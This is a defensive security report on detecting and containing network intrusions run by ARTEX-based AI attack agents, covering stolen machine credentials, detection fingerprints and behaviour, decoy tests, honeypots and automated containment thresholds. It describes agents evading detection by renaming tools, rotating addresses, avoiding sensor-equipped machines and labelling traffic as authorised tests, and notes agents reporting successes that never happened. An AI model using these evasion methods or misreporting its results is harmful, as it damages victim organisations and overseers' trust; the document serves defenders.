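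Some attack paths begin outside the organisation. The FBI saw attackers abuse cloud trust relationships from a partner's account and use a supplier's stolen credentials to enter a customer's systems. The customer can see and limit the permissions it gave the supplier but can't map the supplier's network.

Maps also go out of date whenever someone changes a permission or connects a new service. A finished map would help any intruder who finds it, so the organisation should protect it as carefully as an administrator's password.

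These limits are a reason to keep using severity scores as a second opinion. A computer listed as isolated may not be. If a technician once connected the laboratory computer to the office network to copy some files and never unplugged it, the 9.1 flaw belongs much higher on the list. A sensible compromise is to treat the BOD 26-04 deadlines as a minimum and to fix any flaw on a known path to critical systems sooner, whether or not it is in the catalogue.

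### Keys and accounts that software uses

Software often needs to sign in with nobody present, so developers give it a stored key. The program must be able to read the key, so it is frequently kept in a file or a code repository. The key typically works without a second factor and may work from any network address. If nobody set an expiry date, it can still give access to the system years after it leaks.

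Exposed credentials suit agents, which can search a repository's entire history, try each key they find and move on in seconds. The FBI says intruders hijack service accounts and tokens because these blend into normal business operations, so the intruders don't need to install malware. In one ARTEX case, exposed cloud credentials let agents modify the infrastructure that distributed an iPhone app. Morey Haber of BeyondTrust, quoted by Todd, describes ARTEX as "logging in with keys it finds lying around". BeyondTrust has a commercial interest in this view because it sells software for managing privileged accounts, but the ConnectWise compromise supports Haber's description.

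*FBI's Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers' use of AI tools* (Otto, 2026) describes a 90-day campaign of warnings that the FBI began on 30 November. Stolen software credentials are one of six developments the campaign covers. The campaign advises replacing permanent machine credentials with short-lived tokens that have tight, task-specific permissions.

#### How short-lived tokens work

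A program that reads invoices from cloud storage can request a temporary token each time it starts work instead of keeping a permanent key. The cloud platform provides a signed statement identifying the program, for example as the invoicing program running on a particular server. The token service checks its rules and issues a token, which is signed data listing the holder's identity, permissions and expiry time. This token might allow the program to read a single folder for 15 minutes. The storage system checks the signature, expiry time and permissions at every request. The program requests another token shortly before the 15 minutes are up.

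A token that expires after 15 minutes is useless to anyone who finds it in an old file a month later, but an attacker who steals it while it is valid can still use it. At the 270 commands an hour that Huntress measured, an agent could issue about 67 commands in 15 minutes. A short lifetime therefore protects mainly against old leaks, and narrow permissions do more against a fast agent.

An intruder who controls the server can also request fresh tokens as the program would. In the FBI's cases, attackers used a flaw in a web application to query a cloud metadata service, which commonly supplies temporary credentials to programs on the server. They also forged an administrator's token using authentication keys that nobody had replaced. A token service depends on its own signing key, which needs stricter protection and regular replacement.

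#### What migration costs

Staff time is most of the cost of replacing keys with tokens. Someone has to find each key, work out which programs use it, change them to request tokens, test the result and disable the old key. If an organisation has 400 keys and each takes six hours, the work would take one full-time person 2,400 hours, or 60 weeks. Both the number of keys and the hours per key are assumptions, and six hours could be far too low for a key that a dozen undocumented programs share. Disabling such a key too early can stop payroll or shipping.

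Some old systems and suppliers' products accept only permanent keys. The organisation can still limit what those keys can do, restrict the addresses they work from and replace them on a schedule. Programs that use temporary tokens depend on the token service and stop working soon after it fails.

It makes sense to start with keys on paths to critical systems. For the manufacturer, that means the build-server key, even if the other 399 have to wait. The list of keys and their users will also help staff revoke credentials during an attack or replace them afterwards.

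### Testing one's own network automatically

A company that commissions a penetration test every March may not learn about a portal opened in April until the following March. The FBI objects that periodic tests also measure resilience only against human-paced attacks. It recommends automated testing to find logical routes to higher privileges before automated attackers do.

*Defending against ARTEX with Microsoft Perception* (Pulapaka, 2026) presents a Microsoft product that turns an article about a threat into exposure checks, detections and prioritised fixes. Synack also promotes its own services when it argues for continuous validation. Buyers can test these products and services cheaply by planting a few known weaknesses, such as an unnecessary permission and a fake key in a test repository, and checking which ones they find.

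Automated testing carries risks. An agent with permission to try attacks may change data or crash an old system. If it guesses passwords, it can trigger account lockouts, as Storm-0940 did, and keep staff from logging in. The agent may also hold powerful credentials. Unless the model runs locally, details of the network's weaknesses go to an outside AI provider. The downloaded framework can itself be compromised, as the backdoored ARTEX package was.

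The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* argues that defenders can do much with AI but can't use it in the same way as attackers. One difference is that an attacker loses little when an agent breaks something, while a defender has to keep the hospital or factory running. It is safer to begin with read-only tests, on a copy of the system where possible, with a fixed list of targets and a person who can stop the run. People should confirm the findings before anyone acts on them, since agents sometimes report successes that never happened.

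Tests can also create a blind spot, because security teams often set their alarms to ignore traffic from approved testers. The FBI warns that attackers may label their own traffic with words such as "authorized" or "security-scan", and one of its examples of an ARTEX label is "artex-auth-pentest". An exception should therefore depend on the tester's known address and an agreed time, never on the label alone.

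### Checking that each measure is in place

In CISA's 2023 case, intruders signed in with a former contractor's administrator credentials, although the organisation confirmed that it had disabled the account beforehand. Whatever the explanation, confirming that a login no longer works requires trying it as well as checking the account record.

Most of the checks below need no special product, and staff can repeat them after every major change.

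| Measure | Check | Result that reveals a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Search public certificate records for the organisation's domain names | A live system that has no owner |
| Restricted administration interfaces | Try to open each one from an ordinary home connection | A login page appears |
| Patching | Read the software version on the machine itself | The patching tool reports a fix, but the old version is still running |
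| Phishing-resistant login | Try to sign in to each service, including old mail protocols, with only a password | The service accepts it |
| Least privilege | Use a test account with a program's permissions to open data the program doesn't need | The data opens |
| Segmentation | Try to connect from a test machine in one segment to a server in another | The connection succeeds |
| Sensor coverage | Run the vendor's harmless test file on a sample of machines from the directory, not from the sensor's own list | No alert arrives |
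| Short-lived tokens | Reuse a token after its expiry time, and try the permanent key it replaced | Either one still works |

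## Detecting an intrusion run by AI agents

Defenders can search for traces of a particular tool, such as the word "artex" in a log entry. They can also watch for behaviour that most agents share, such as a burst of requests in which each failure leads within seconds to a slightly different attempt. Traces clearly identify a tool, but anyone who edits the tool can remove them. Behaviour is harder to disguise, but a lot of ordinary software behaves similarly.

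Nearly all the published signals of an intrusion run by AI agents come from the FBI, CISA and security companies. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries*, a November 2026 post by a company that sells decoys for catching intruders, relays a warning from Google that detecting an attack in time does little if the attacker still completes the objective. Mandiant's advice favours detection based on behaviour. Kutscher notes that spies and criminals keep abusing legitimate tools and built-in functions, so security software that relies on malware signatures is not enough. Separate guidance from Google recommends keeping logs for at least a year and planting honey tokens, which are fake credentials that raise an alarm when someone uses them. Neither Mandiant's advice nor this guidance is specific to ARTEX.

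### Fingerprints

Many attackers leave ARTEX's own labels in place. The FBI's 5 December announcement, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), gives "artex-auth-pentest" as an example of a user agent, the text a program sends with each web request to identify itself. The word "artex" can also appear in file names, sometimes with sequential numbers.

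McCarthy and Ramati (2026), in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, describe similar labels in attacks on cloud systems. Both work for Wiz, Google's cloud-security company, but their post is separate from the Mandiant and GTIG guidance. The agents they tracked put "pentest", "probe" and "recon" into user agents, usernames and the names of cloud resources, along with a task number that kept rising. Such labels make sense in software built for authorised tests, because the customer needs to tell the test from a real attack and clean up afterwards. Criminals who use the same software without changing its settings probably get the labels too.

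The task numbers, which ARTEX calls intent IDs, can also link victims. If two companies' logs contain IDs that are close together, the same ARTEX installation may have attacked both. Wiz combined these IDs with evidence of an unusual build of the library that programs use to control Amazon's cloud and overlapping relay addresses used by the attacker. With varying confidence, it tied one campaign to more than a dozen organisations between late October and mid-November.

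| Trace | Reported by | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| "artex" in user agents and file names | FBI | One edit removes it, and Artex is also a British brand of textured wall coating |
| "artx" in command lines, a folder name and the names of cloud roles | CrowdStrike, according to Trent | It comes from one group's campaign, and a search for the full word "artex" misses it |
| "pentest", "probe" or "recon" with rising numbers | McCarthy and Ramati | Authorised testers use the same words |
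| "zz" strings | Huntress | The letters occur in "pizza" and, by chance, in encoded data |
| Intent IDs | Huntress, McCarthy and Ramati | A fork can change the format or drop the IDs |
| Known IP addresses | FBI | Attackers move on, and the next user of the address may be harmless |

The simplest way to evade most of these searches is to rename the tool. Wiz says ARTEX has hundreds of forks, and some have names, such as AntiFox, that a search for "artex" would miss. Wiz also warns against reading too much into a match. Many unrelated operators use ARTEX, so two companies that both find the word in their logs may have different attackers.

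User agents are weak evidence because the sender can set them to anything. The FBI says attackers may change theirs after the initial reconnaissance, for example by adding the victim's domain name. The original user agent may therefore appear only in the first minutes of an attack, and defenders can find it later if they have kept the web logs from that stage. The added domain name is also a clue, since an ordinary visitor's browser doesn't put the site's name in its user agent.

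#### The FBI's address list

The December announcement lists about 100 IP addresses. The FBI asks organisations to investigate them before blocking any, because cloud providers reassign addresses and one that an attacker used in November may now belong to a harmless business. It describes the list as infrastructure observed in the past, which defenders should check against their own current records or other intelligence.

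Lists of attackers' addresses go out of date quickly. Half of the 8,427 consoles that The Hacker News reported stayed reachable for eight days or less, so the FBI's list of 100 addresses covers a small part of what attackers have used. Many attackers also relay their traffic through home internet connections rented from proxy services. In the campaign that Wiz tracked, almost every request came from a different connection, and a single operator used more than 220 addresses against one target, over twice as many as the FBI's whole list. McCarthy and Ramati conclude that blocking addresses and sharing lists of them "do very little" against such campaigns.

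The list is more useful for checking past activity. A company can search its logs from October and November for the addresses and see what each one did. A single request for the home page is little evidence of an intrusion, but if an address tried 40 passwords on the supplier portal, the company should find out whether any of them worked.

### Behaviour

The FBI names three common characteristics of agents: they make decisions fast, quickly change requests that failed, and use credentials they have just discovered. Suppose a program requests a customer record and the server rejects the request because a field is missing. Two seconds later the program sends the request again with the field filled in. The server now rejects it because the account lacks permission, and the program switches to an account whose password it read in a configuration file a minute earlier. This combination of speed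 and adaptation points to an agent, because a simple script would have continued down its list regardless of the reply, and a person would have needed longer to make the same choices.

The FBI also mentions accounts created within seconds and queries to several APIs in rapid succession, though it says other AI frameworks make such queries too. CISA recommends monitoring for high-volume bursts of activity and for disabled security tools. It also advises checking outgoing traffic for deviations from a system's normal operations, because the frameworks may connect to external services while they exploit a flaw or copy data out. In an example from the FBI's November alert, ARTEX queried a public service to find out which country the victim was in. Such a query would be unusual from a database server that normally connects only to the company's own applications.

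These signals still work if the framework is renamed. Wiz says its existing rules caught much of the activity without using any information about the framework. A human intruder doing the same things by hand would also have triggered those rules. Inside one victim's cluster, a group of machines that runs applications together, Wiz's sensor flagged new containers with excessive privileges and scripts that tried to access cloud credentials.

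Behavioural rules can also miss attacks. A rule that counts requests per address would probably miss Wiz's attacker, who used a different address for almost every request. Counting by account or by target system works better. An attacker can also stay below the threshold by telling the agents to slow down, though this gives up some of their advantage.

Watching for disabled security tools doesn't help when the agents avoid the machines that run them. Trent quotes a Chinese-language instruction from the operator of the VAPOR PANDA campaign, which told the agents to find Windows machines without CrowdStrike's sensor by checking running programs and folder listings. This search may be visible on machines that do have a sensor. Trent also argues that sign-in records and cloud logs become more valuable when the attacker is avoiding the endpoints.

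Trent also suggests looking for unusually heavy traffic to AI models, since one intrusion used about 1.4 billion tokens on planning. This would rarely work for a victim, because the planning traffic normally runs between the attacker's server and the AI provider, outside the victim's network. It could help an organisation whose AI keys the attacker has stolen, because the tokens would appear on its bill.

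The hardest false alarms may come from the organisation's own AI tools. Like an attacking agent, a coding assistant runs commands quickly, reads the error and tries again with a small change. A rule that flags this pattern on every system will flag developers constantly. The rule makes more sense on systems where nobody should be experimenting, such as domain controllers and backup servers.

### The Huntress investigations

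Huntress found two fingerprints of ARTEX, "zz" strings and leaked intent IDs, alongside the rate of 270 commands an hour. It considers ARTEX-assisted intrusions noisy enough for defenders to spot. The intent IDs are the best evidence that ARTEX was involved, because "zz" can appear by accident but ordinary software would not normally number its tasks in ARTEX's format.

Huntress has less direct evidence on the ConnectWise attack, which Microsoft says an AI agent drove. Huntress' *AI, Scripts, Operator* finds the company's telemetry (the activity records its sensors send back) consistent with Microsoft's account, and describes scripted tooling that an operator steered. However, a skilled person with good scripts might leave similar records. Whether an agent or a person drove the attack hardly matters to the victim in the first hour, but it matters more to investigators, who need to know whether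 a tool that tests everything it can reach has been through the network.

A list of commands needs careful reading because it can mix an attacker's commands with legitimate ones. Huntress' *Codex Red* describes an earlier incident on a Linux machine where this happened, and analysts had to separate the two using other data the sensor had collected. Huntress adds that attackers increasingly clear the logs when they finish, so a live record from the machine can be the only one left.

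Dekel and Fakterman (2026) of Palo Alto Networks reached a similar view from other campaigns. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, they found that attackers' agents used standard tools but left distinct operational traces. A defender who looks only for unfamiliar malware could miss such an intrusion, even though the way the agents used the tools revealed them.

### Why the agents are noisy

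An agent can make an extra attempt with almost no effort, so it has little reason to be selective. ARTEX also tracks what it hasn't tried yet. In one of Tracebit's tests, the console showed that the agents had tested 248 of 349 systems and other assets, and the planner created a task to review the rest. A human intruder who had already found a good way in would probably not have tested the other 101.

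An intrusion run by AI agents can be conspicuous. The FBI's alert mentions more than 500 requests in a search for hidden web directories. Tracebit relays three cases from Google. In one, an agent generated 240 log events while trying to get from database access to running commands on the server. Another is probably the FBI's case, in which an agent read 110,000 directory entries from a single domain controller. In the third, an agent used an application's notification feature to email more than 1,300 employees. Tracebit points out that nobody has a detection rule for that. A help desk that passed the first few complaints to the security team would have been as effective as a rule.

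An agent's noisy activity helps defenders only if someone or something responds before the attacker has finished. Assuming the server in the first case recorded 50,000 events in the same hour, the agent's 240 were about 0.5% of them. Florian Roth, quoted by Zorz, says an alert can arrive in seconds, while deciding to take a production system offline "can still take an hour". According to Tracebit, Google has seen one attacker go from a first compromised account to deep access in about four hours, and once in 15 minutes. Cisco Talos thinks the frameworks can work too fast for people to identify, assess and react to an attack.

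Zorz adds that the tools trade stealth for speed "for now". Quieter tools are likely, since operators can already steer the agents and anyone can modify the code. But agents make some of their noise by searching widely, which is also how they find forgotten weaknesses. A quieter agent would have to search less or take longer, and either would help the defender.

### A false-alarm calculation

A rule can catch nearly every attack and still be useless if attacks are rare. The figures below are assumptions for a medium-sized company and could be very different for another company.

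Suppose the company's systems handle 10,000 sessions a day, where a session is one continuous visit by a person or program. Over 100 days, attacking agents account for ten of the million sessions. A detection rule flags sessions that send bursts of requests, changing and resending the ones that fail. It catches 95% of the hostile sessions but also flags 1% of the ordinary ones, such as those from monitoring software and badly written apps.

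The company then narrows the rule to flag a burst only if a credential new to that session appears within minutes. Of the bursts the first rule flagged, 80% of the hostile ones and 0.5% of the ordinary ones meet this condition. Finally, the company plants a decoy key, which 70% of the hostile sessions use and staff or software trigger by accident twice in the 100 days.

| Rule | Attacks caught | False alarms | Chance that an alert is real |
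|---|---|---|---|
| Burst of modified requests | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Burst plus a new credential | 7.6 | 50 | 13% |
| Use of the decoy key | 7 | 2 | 78% |

The first rule produces about 100 alerts a day. At 20 minutes each, investigating them would take 33 hours a day, or four full-time analysts, to find one attack about every ten days. The analysts would soon stop reading them. The second rule misses two more attacks but produces only one alert every two days, so an analyst can investigate each one properly.

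The chance that an alert is real depends heavily on how common attacks are. With one hostile session in the 100 days instead of ten, it drops to 1.5% for the second rule and 26% for the decoy.

They also depend on what counts as a new credential. A company that has replaced its permanent keys with 15-minute tokens creates new credentials all day. If 20% of the ordinary bursts involved a new token, the second rule would produce 2,000 false alarms, and only 0.4% of its alerts would be real. A narrower condition avoids this, such as flagging a token only when it appears on a machine other than the one that requested it.

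The calculation above excludes authorised penetration tests, which need separate treatment because a tester running ARTEX looks exactly like a criminal running it. An analyst who sees the activity must be able to reach, at any hour, someone who knows whether a test is under way and knows its addresses and schedule. Otherwise, the analyst must either interrupt a test that the company is paying for or assume that the activity is harmless. Assuming it is harmless is much more dangerous, and the labels make analysts more likely to do so.

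### Decoys

A decoy, which security companies also call a canary, is an account, key or file that has no legitimate use. For example, a company might create a key for its cloud platform, give it no permissions and leave it in a configuration file on a build server. If anyone tries the key, the platform refuses and records the attempt, which triggers an alert identifying the key. Because the company knows where it left the key, it knows which machine the intruder has probably reached. A fake account works the same way when someone tries to sign in. A fake file works only if the system records each time someone opens it.

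Decoys are well suited to detecting fast agents. A careful human intruder might be suspicious of an administrator's password left in a folder called "backup", but an agent that tests every credential it finds will probably test that one too. The more widely it searches, the more decoys it meets. Renaming the tool doesn't prevent an alert, because the alert depends on what the agent accesses.

#### Tracebit's tests

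The most detailed evidence comes from Tracebit, which gave agents limited initial access to a replica of an Amazon cloud environment with real attack paths and decoys. The agents ran on AntiFox, the ARTEX fork, with six AI models. They touched a decoy in all 59 runs.

| Model | Median time to first decoy | Runs that reached an objective | Median time to first objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 1 min 31 s | 1 of 10 | 12 min 22 s |
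| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 min 46 s | 2 of 10 | 19 min 10 s |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 min 43 s | 5 of 9 | 48 min 18 s |
| Kimi K3 | 3 min 54 s | 1 of 10 | 34 min 4 s |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4 min 6 s | 2 of 10 | 39 min 13 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12 min 36 s | 0 of 10 | None |

With five of the six models, the median time to the first decoy was under five minutes. In a run on another fork, agents using GLM-5.3 first touched a decoy after 5 minutes 24 seconds and reached an objective after 54 minutes 18 seconds, so the result doesn't depend on AntiFox alone.

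The environment also contained nine traps, which Tracebit calls Context Bombs, meant to mislead the agents. One was a fake penetration-test report that listed resources with real weaknesses and described them as decoys. The agents reached an objective in 58 of 60 runs without decoys or traps, and in 11 of 59 runs with them. The test doesn't show how much each trap contributed. A plain decoy key raises an alarm but doesn't stop an agent, so a company that plants only keys shouldn't expect the same drop in successful attacks.

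The decoys detected the agents in all 59 runs, but this result is limited evidence because Tracebit sells decoys and built the test environment itself. The agents started inside a cloud account, whereas an intruder who enters through a customer portal or a partner's login may never encounter the decoys. The published results don't include a false-alarm rate for ordinary staff and software, and no human operator tried to steer the agents away from anything suspicious. Even within this environment, the result is statistically compatible with a miss rate of up to about 5%.

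A decoy is most valuable when its alert can trigger containment without waiting for approval. With GLM-5.3, the gap between the median time to the first decoy and the median time to the first objective was about 45 minutes, though this comparison is rough because fewer runs reached an objective. In the earlier example of a company whose response takes 90 minutes, suppose a decoy alert arrives at once and an analyst needs five minutes to confirm it. Escalation, approval and action still take an hour, so the company acts after 65 minutes, about 20 minutes too late.

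#### Placing and maintaining decoys

Decoys work best along the routes an intruder would take, such as next to real keys on a build server or in a repository where developers once left passwords. They need plausible names and dates, but they must be useless to the intruder, so a fake administrator account should have no administrative privileges.

Legitimate software can trigger decoys, because backup programs copy every file, search tools index them and scanners look for leaked keys. The company should run its decoys for a week or two, see which programs trigger them and exclude only those programs. If it exempted a whole server, an intruder on that server could touch the decoys without raising an alert. A few people need to know where the decoys are, but a list in the shared documentation would help an agent avoid them.

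#### Traps that run code on the attacker's side

A more aggressive approach targets the attacker's software. *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) describes ArtexPot, a set of seven research honeypots from the security company NebuSec. Honeypots are fake systems set up for attackers to find. In laboratory tests against one version of ARTEX, six of them ran NebuSec's code inside the agent's container, the enclosed environment where it works, in 33 of 36 runs. The seventh succeeded in all eight of its runs. The honeypots that worked did not rely on hidden instructions to the AI model.

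David cautions that this is not a real-world success rate, and a new version of ARTEX could fix the weaknesses. Most companies should leave the technique to researchers, because running code on someone else's computer can be illegal even when that person is attacking, and the computer may belong to another victim. David's lesson for legitimate testers is to give each agent task a disposable environment with no secrets and limited network access.

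### The logs that must already exist

Nobody can turn on logging for the previous week. Fingerprints, behavioural rules and decoys all depend on records that existed before the attack, and the following would cover most of the signals above:

- Sign-in records for people and software, including failures, new accounts, password resets and new keys on existing applications. The FBI has seen ARTEX intruders add credentials to applications that the victim already trusted.
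- Cloud activity logs that show who took on which role, created which machine and requested temporary credentials.
- Web and programming-interface logs with the full user agent, the account and the server's reply. Without the reply, nobody can see that a request failed and came back modified.
- Commands and new programs on each computer, from the endpoint sensor. Google's general guidance also names macOS, VMware and PowerShell logs, and the FBI saw intruders run PowerShell scripts against domain controllers.
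- Directory queries on domain controllers, which would show a single account reading 110,000 entries.
- Outgoing connections, from the firewall and from the service that looks up internet names.
- Changes in code repositories and automated build systems. In the successful attack that Wiz describes, the intruder went from private repositories to the cloud through the victim's build system.
- Reports from the security tools themselves, with an alert when one goes quiet. A disabled sensor sends nothing, so a rule that waits for a suspicious event will never notice it.

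In earlier research on BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that spies installed on network appliances, Google found that organisations often have poor inventories of these devices, don't monitor them and leave them out of central logging. Many appliances can't run an endpoint sensor, so the logs they send elsewhere may be the only record of what happened on them.

CISA advises collecting logs in a separate security information and event management (SIEM) platform, which gathers records from many sources and searches them for suspicious patterns. Defenders should monitor the platform and protect it from tampering. Each system should send its records as events happen, because an intruder could delete them before a scheduled copy is made. The SIEM should also have its own administrator accounts. If it accepts the company's ordinary administrator logins, an intruder who takes over the directory can delete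 the evidence.

Cloud platforms often deliver activity logs several minutes after the event, which would use up much of the time to respond to a 15-minute attack. A company can measure the delay by using one of its own decoy keys and timing how long the alert takes to arrive.

Google recommends keeping logs for a year or more. Mandiant found that espionage intrusions in 2025 went unnoticed for a median of 122 days, so a company that deletes logs after 90 days would often lose the record of how the intruder got in. Older logs can be moved to cheaper, slower storage, as long as nobody with an ordinary administrator's account can erase them. Staff can check this by signing in with such an account and trying to delete a test log.

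## Deciding which containment steps run automatically

In many organisations, an analyst who sees a convincing alert needs approval before disconnecting anything. Approval took 30 of the 90 minutes in the response worked out above, and removing it let the defenders act in time. But without that step, software or one person on a night shift can stop a service that customers depend on.

### What the agencies advise

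The FBI gives the most direct advice. In its December announcement, it tells organisations to configure core containment actions, such as revoking compromised credentials and isolating affected systems, to "execute automatically". Security staff then review the activity and decide what else to do.

CISA instead advises organisations to designate authorised users who can carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident. A person still has to act, but doesn't need an executive's approval first. Eddy (2026) describes this as advance authorisation in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*.

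The FBI's Countershift campaign is closer to CISA's position. It runs until 1 March and involves all 55 FBI field offices (Sanders, 2026, *FBI launches new plan to protect Americans from cyberattacks*). The campaign advises organisations to decide in advance who can act in an emergency and to know how to shut off each key that software uses (gHale, 2026, *As Threats Evolve, FBI Helps Operators Keep Pace*). It also urges security teams to decide who can approve actions that may interrupt critical services (Mboizi, 2026, *FBI Countershift Pushes for Faster Cyber Response*). The FBI therefore wants some actions to run without anyone's permission and others to have a named approver, and each organisation must decide beforehand which are which.

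CISA's alert refers readers to Google's post for remediation guidance against machine-speed intrusions but doesn't repeat the recommendations. Mandiant separately advises treating routine malware alerts as urgent, which also supports responding quickly.

Acting fast on one stolen login may not be enough. In the ransomware case that lasted under 10 hours, Unit 42 found that agents had set up overlapping ways back in through SSH keys (which let someone log in to a server without a password), cloud identities, small cloud programs, the settings that restart containers and the pipelines that build software. Unit 42 recommends "synchronized containment", which here means closing all known routes at once. Closing them one at a time helps the attacker, because ARTEX agents switch to another path when blocked, according to Trent.

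### Who decides at 2 a.m.

A containment action can have one of three levels of approval: software acts alone and staff review the result, one authorised person decides, or a senior manager decides. NCSC guidance on AI agents, as summarised by the technology news site DIGIT, similarly distinguishes systems where people approve each action, systems where people watch and can intervene, and systems where nobody reviews anything. How closely people supervise an automatic action can depend on the time of day. If software isolates a server at 11 a.m., an analyst can check the decision within minutes. At 2 a.m. there may be no review until morning, so a mistake could go uncorrected for hours longer.

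Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, quotes several practitioners on this problem. Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos describes someone at a small water utility who gets an alert at 2 a.m. and has to work out what to disconnect without interrupting the water supply. The utility could work this out on a weekday afternoon instead, and the result might fit on one page:

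- Office computers and email: disconnect at once. Staff can use the telephone until morning.
- Billing server: disconnect. Some bills will go out a day late.
- The supplier's remote-maintenance link: disconnect unless a repair is in progress. An engineer can drive to the site.
- Pump controllers: leave them running and call the plant operator, who knows whether staff can run the pumps by hand.

Louis Eichenbaum of ColorTokens adds that a rural hospital or a water utility may have nobody watching alerts overnight. Naming an authorised person does little good if that person is asleep when an alert arrives.

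John Strand of Black Hills Information Security tells organisations to hire now, but Roy Katmor of Orchid Security says companies can't counter autonomous attacks "by simply hiring more people", and wants practical standards for automated containment. Katmor's company sells identity security, so this view suits its business. But keeping one person on watch for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time staff, before allowing for holidays and illness. A utility with three IT staff can't do that, so it needs either automation or a shared monitoring service, which Thomas and Eichenbaum both want the federal government to fund.

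### Six actions and their order

The table lists actions from least to most disruptive. The order and approval levels are based on how sign-in systems and networks generally work, and are not official advice.

| Action | What it stops | What it breaks | How to reverse it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End sessions | Use of a stolen login session | Users lose unsaved work | Users sign in again | Automatic |
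| Revoke tokens and keys | Access with a credential stolen from software | Every program that shares the credential | Reactivate the key, or issue a new one if the theft was real | Automatic if the company knows which programs use it, otherwise one person |
| Disable accounts | New sign-ins as that person or program | The person's work, or the service that runs under the account | Re-enable the account with new credentials | Automatic for ordinary staff, one person for administrators and services |
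| Isolate machines | Spread from the machine and remote control of it | Everything the machine provides | Release it through the sensor or the network | Automatic for laptops, one person for ordinary servers, senior for critical ones |
| Block outbound traffic | Theft of data and remote control over outgoing connections | Updates, email, payments and cloud services | Remove the firewall rule | Automatic for one ordinary server, senior for a whole site |
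| Cut supplier connections | Entry through the supplier's accounts | The supplier's service | Issue new credentials once both companies agree | One person for a single account, senior for the whole connection |

Ending a session disrupts the real user so little that it makes sense even on weak evidence. The user can sign in again with a passkey, which an intruder who has only the stolen session lacks. But an intruder who also has the password can get straight back in if the service accepts a password alone. When the evidence is strong, staff should therefore disable the account before ending its sessions. A script can do both within seconds and revoke the account's keys in the same run.

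Whether software can safely revoke a key depends mostly on how well the company has prepared. If the company knows that only its invoicing program uses the key, it can safely automate the step. If a dozen undocumented programs share the key, revoking it could stop payroll. Many platforms let staff deactivate a key without deleting it, so they can easily undo a mistake. Staff can't reactivate a key that was really stolen, so a spare they have already tested will shorten the outage.

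An intruder may have created new access before the alert arrived. According to the FBI, ARTEX intruders have reset passwords, created administrator accounts, made new SSH keys and added credentials to applications that the victim already trusted. An automatic rule should therefore suspend whatever the stolen identity has created or changed recently, such as in the past 24 hours. The time limit prevents the rule from suspending years of legitimate work, but the rule will miss anything the intruder set up earlier.

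An endpoint sensor can cut a machine off from everything except the security team's console, so investigators can still examine it. Staff should leave the machine on, because turning it off erases its memory, which CISA wants teams to be able to capture quickly as evidence. ARTEX intruders look for machines that have no sensor. The company needs another way to isolate these machines, such as a rule on the network switch or in the cloud platform's firewall.

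Isolation also helps against intruders who don't need the company directory. In the FBI's cases, some intruders read the passwords of local administrator accounts on individual computers, and those accounts keep working after staff disable the intruder's directory account. Containers need extra care because many platforms automatically replace one that stops. If the intruder has altered the restart settings, the replacement may also run the intruder's code, so staff have to correct the settings before stopping the container.

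When staff block a server's outgoing traffic, allowing only a short list of necessary destinations is safer than blocking known attackers' addresses, which change constantly. Attackers can still get around the list in two ways. An intruder who has planted a web shell, a hidden page on a web server that accepts commands, can connect from outside, and most firewalls let the replies out. Unit 42 warns that attackers can also run their agents through the victim's own AI services, where the traffic looks normal. If the list includes the company's AI provider, that traffic will get through, so staff should revoke the company's AI keys as well.

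Suspending one supplier account is much like disabling an employee's, but cutting the whole connection is a business decision and often expensive. When ConnectWise suspended its Cloud Backup service, customers went without it for 11 days. Jason Brown of iCOUNTER, quoted by gHale, says companies built their supplier-risk programmes around periodic assessments, not countering an active threat moving through a supplier. A phone number that the supplier's security team answers at night would be a cheap improvement.

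### When to act without asking

A simple rule helps to decide which alerts justify automatic action. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is real, *C* the cost of a false shutdown and *L* the loss that acting avoids. Acting on every such alert costs (1 − *p*) × *C* on average, because the shutdown is wasted only when the alert is false. Ignoring them costs *p* × *L*. Acting is cheaper when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as:

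*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

Suppose that isolating an office file server by mistake costs $20,000 in lost work, and that isolating it during a real attack avoids a loss of $500,000. Isolation is worthwhile if the chance that an alert is real exceeds 20,000 / 520,000, or about 4%. The company should therefore isolate the server automatically even if 24 out of 25 alerts are false.

The threshold changes a great deal from one system to another. All the figures in this table are illustrative.

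| Automatic action | Cost of a false shutdown | Loss avoided | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate an office file server | $20,000 | $500,000 | 4% |
| Isolate a hospital's medication-records server | $3,000,000 | $5,000,000 | 38% |
| Block only that server's outgoing internet traffic | $50,000 | $2,000,000 | 2% |
| Shut down a payment platform in its busiest hour | $2,000,000 | $4,000,000 | 33% |
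| Shut down the same platform at 4 a.m. | $200,000 | $4,000,000 | 5% |

In the false-alarm calculation for detection rules, 0.1% of alerts for bursts of modified requests were real, compared with 13% for bursts with a new credential and 78% for a decoy key. Only the decoy-key alert justifies automatically isolating the hospital's server. The new-credential alert does justify blocking the server's outgoing traffic, so it is worth looking for a narrower action before giving up on automation. The new-credential alert would also justify shutting down the payment platform at 4 a.m., but not in its busiest hour.

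Totals over the calculation's 100 days lead to the same conclusion for the file server. The 13% rule would cause 50 false shutdowns, costing $1 million, and avoid $3.8 million in losses from 7.6 real attacks. The 0.1% rule would cause 10,000 false shutdowns, costing $200 million, and avoid less than $5 million in losses.

#### The alternative is usually a person

The rule above compares acting with doing nothing. If an analyst is on duty, the choice is between acting now and acting after a check, so *L* should include only the loss that happens during the check. If the check takes 30 minutes and a fifth of the $500,000 loss happens in that time, acting at once saves $100,000. The threshold for the file server then rises to about 17% (20,000 / 120,000), so the 13% alert should go to the analyst.

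If nobody will look at the alert for six hours and the whole loss happens in that time, the threshold falls back to 4%, and the same alert should trigger automatic isolation of the server. A company could therefore reasonably let its software take more containment steps automatically at night than during the day. This assumes that the analyst judges alerts correctly, which becomes less likely after many false alarms in a shift.

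#### How far to trust the numbers

Few companies know *C* or *L* well, but rough ranges may be enough. If *C* for the file server is between $10,000 and $100,000 and *L* is between $200,000 and $2 million, the threshold is between 0.5% and 33%. The decoy alert's probability is above this range and the 0.1% alert is below it, so only the 13% alert needs better estimates of *C* and *L*.

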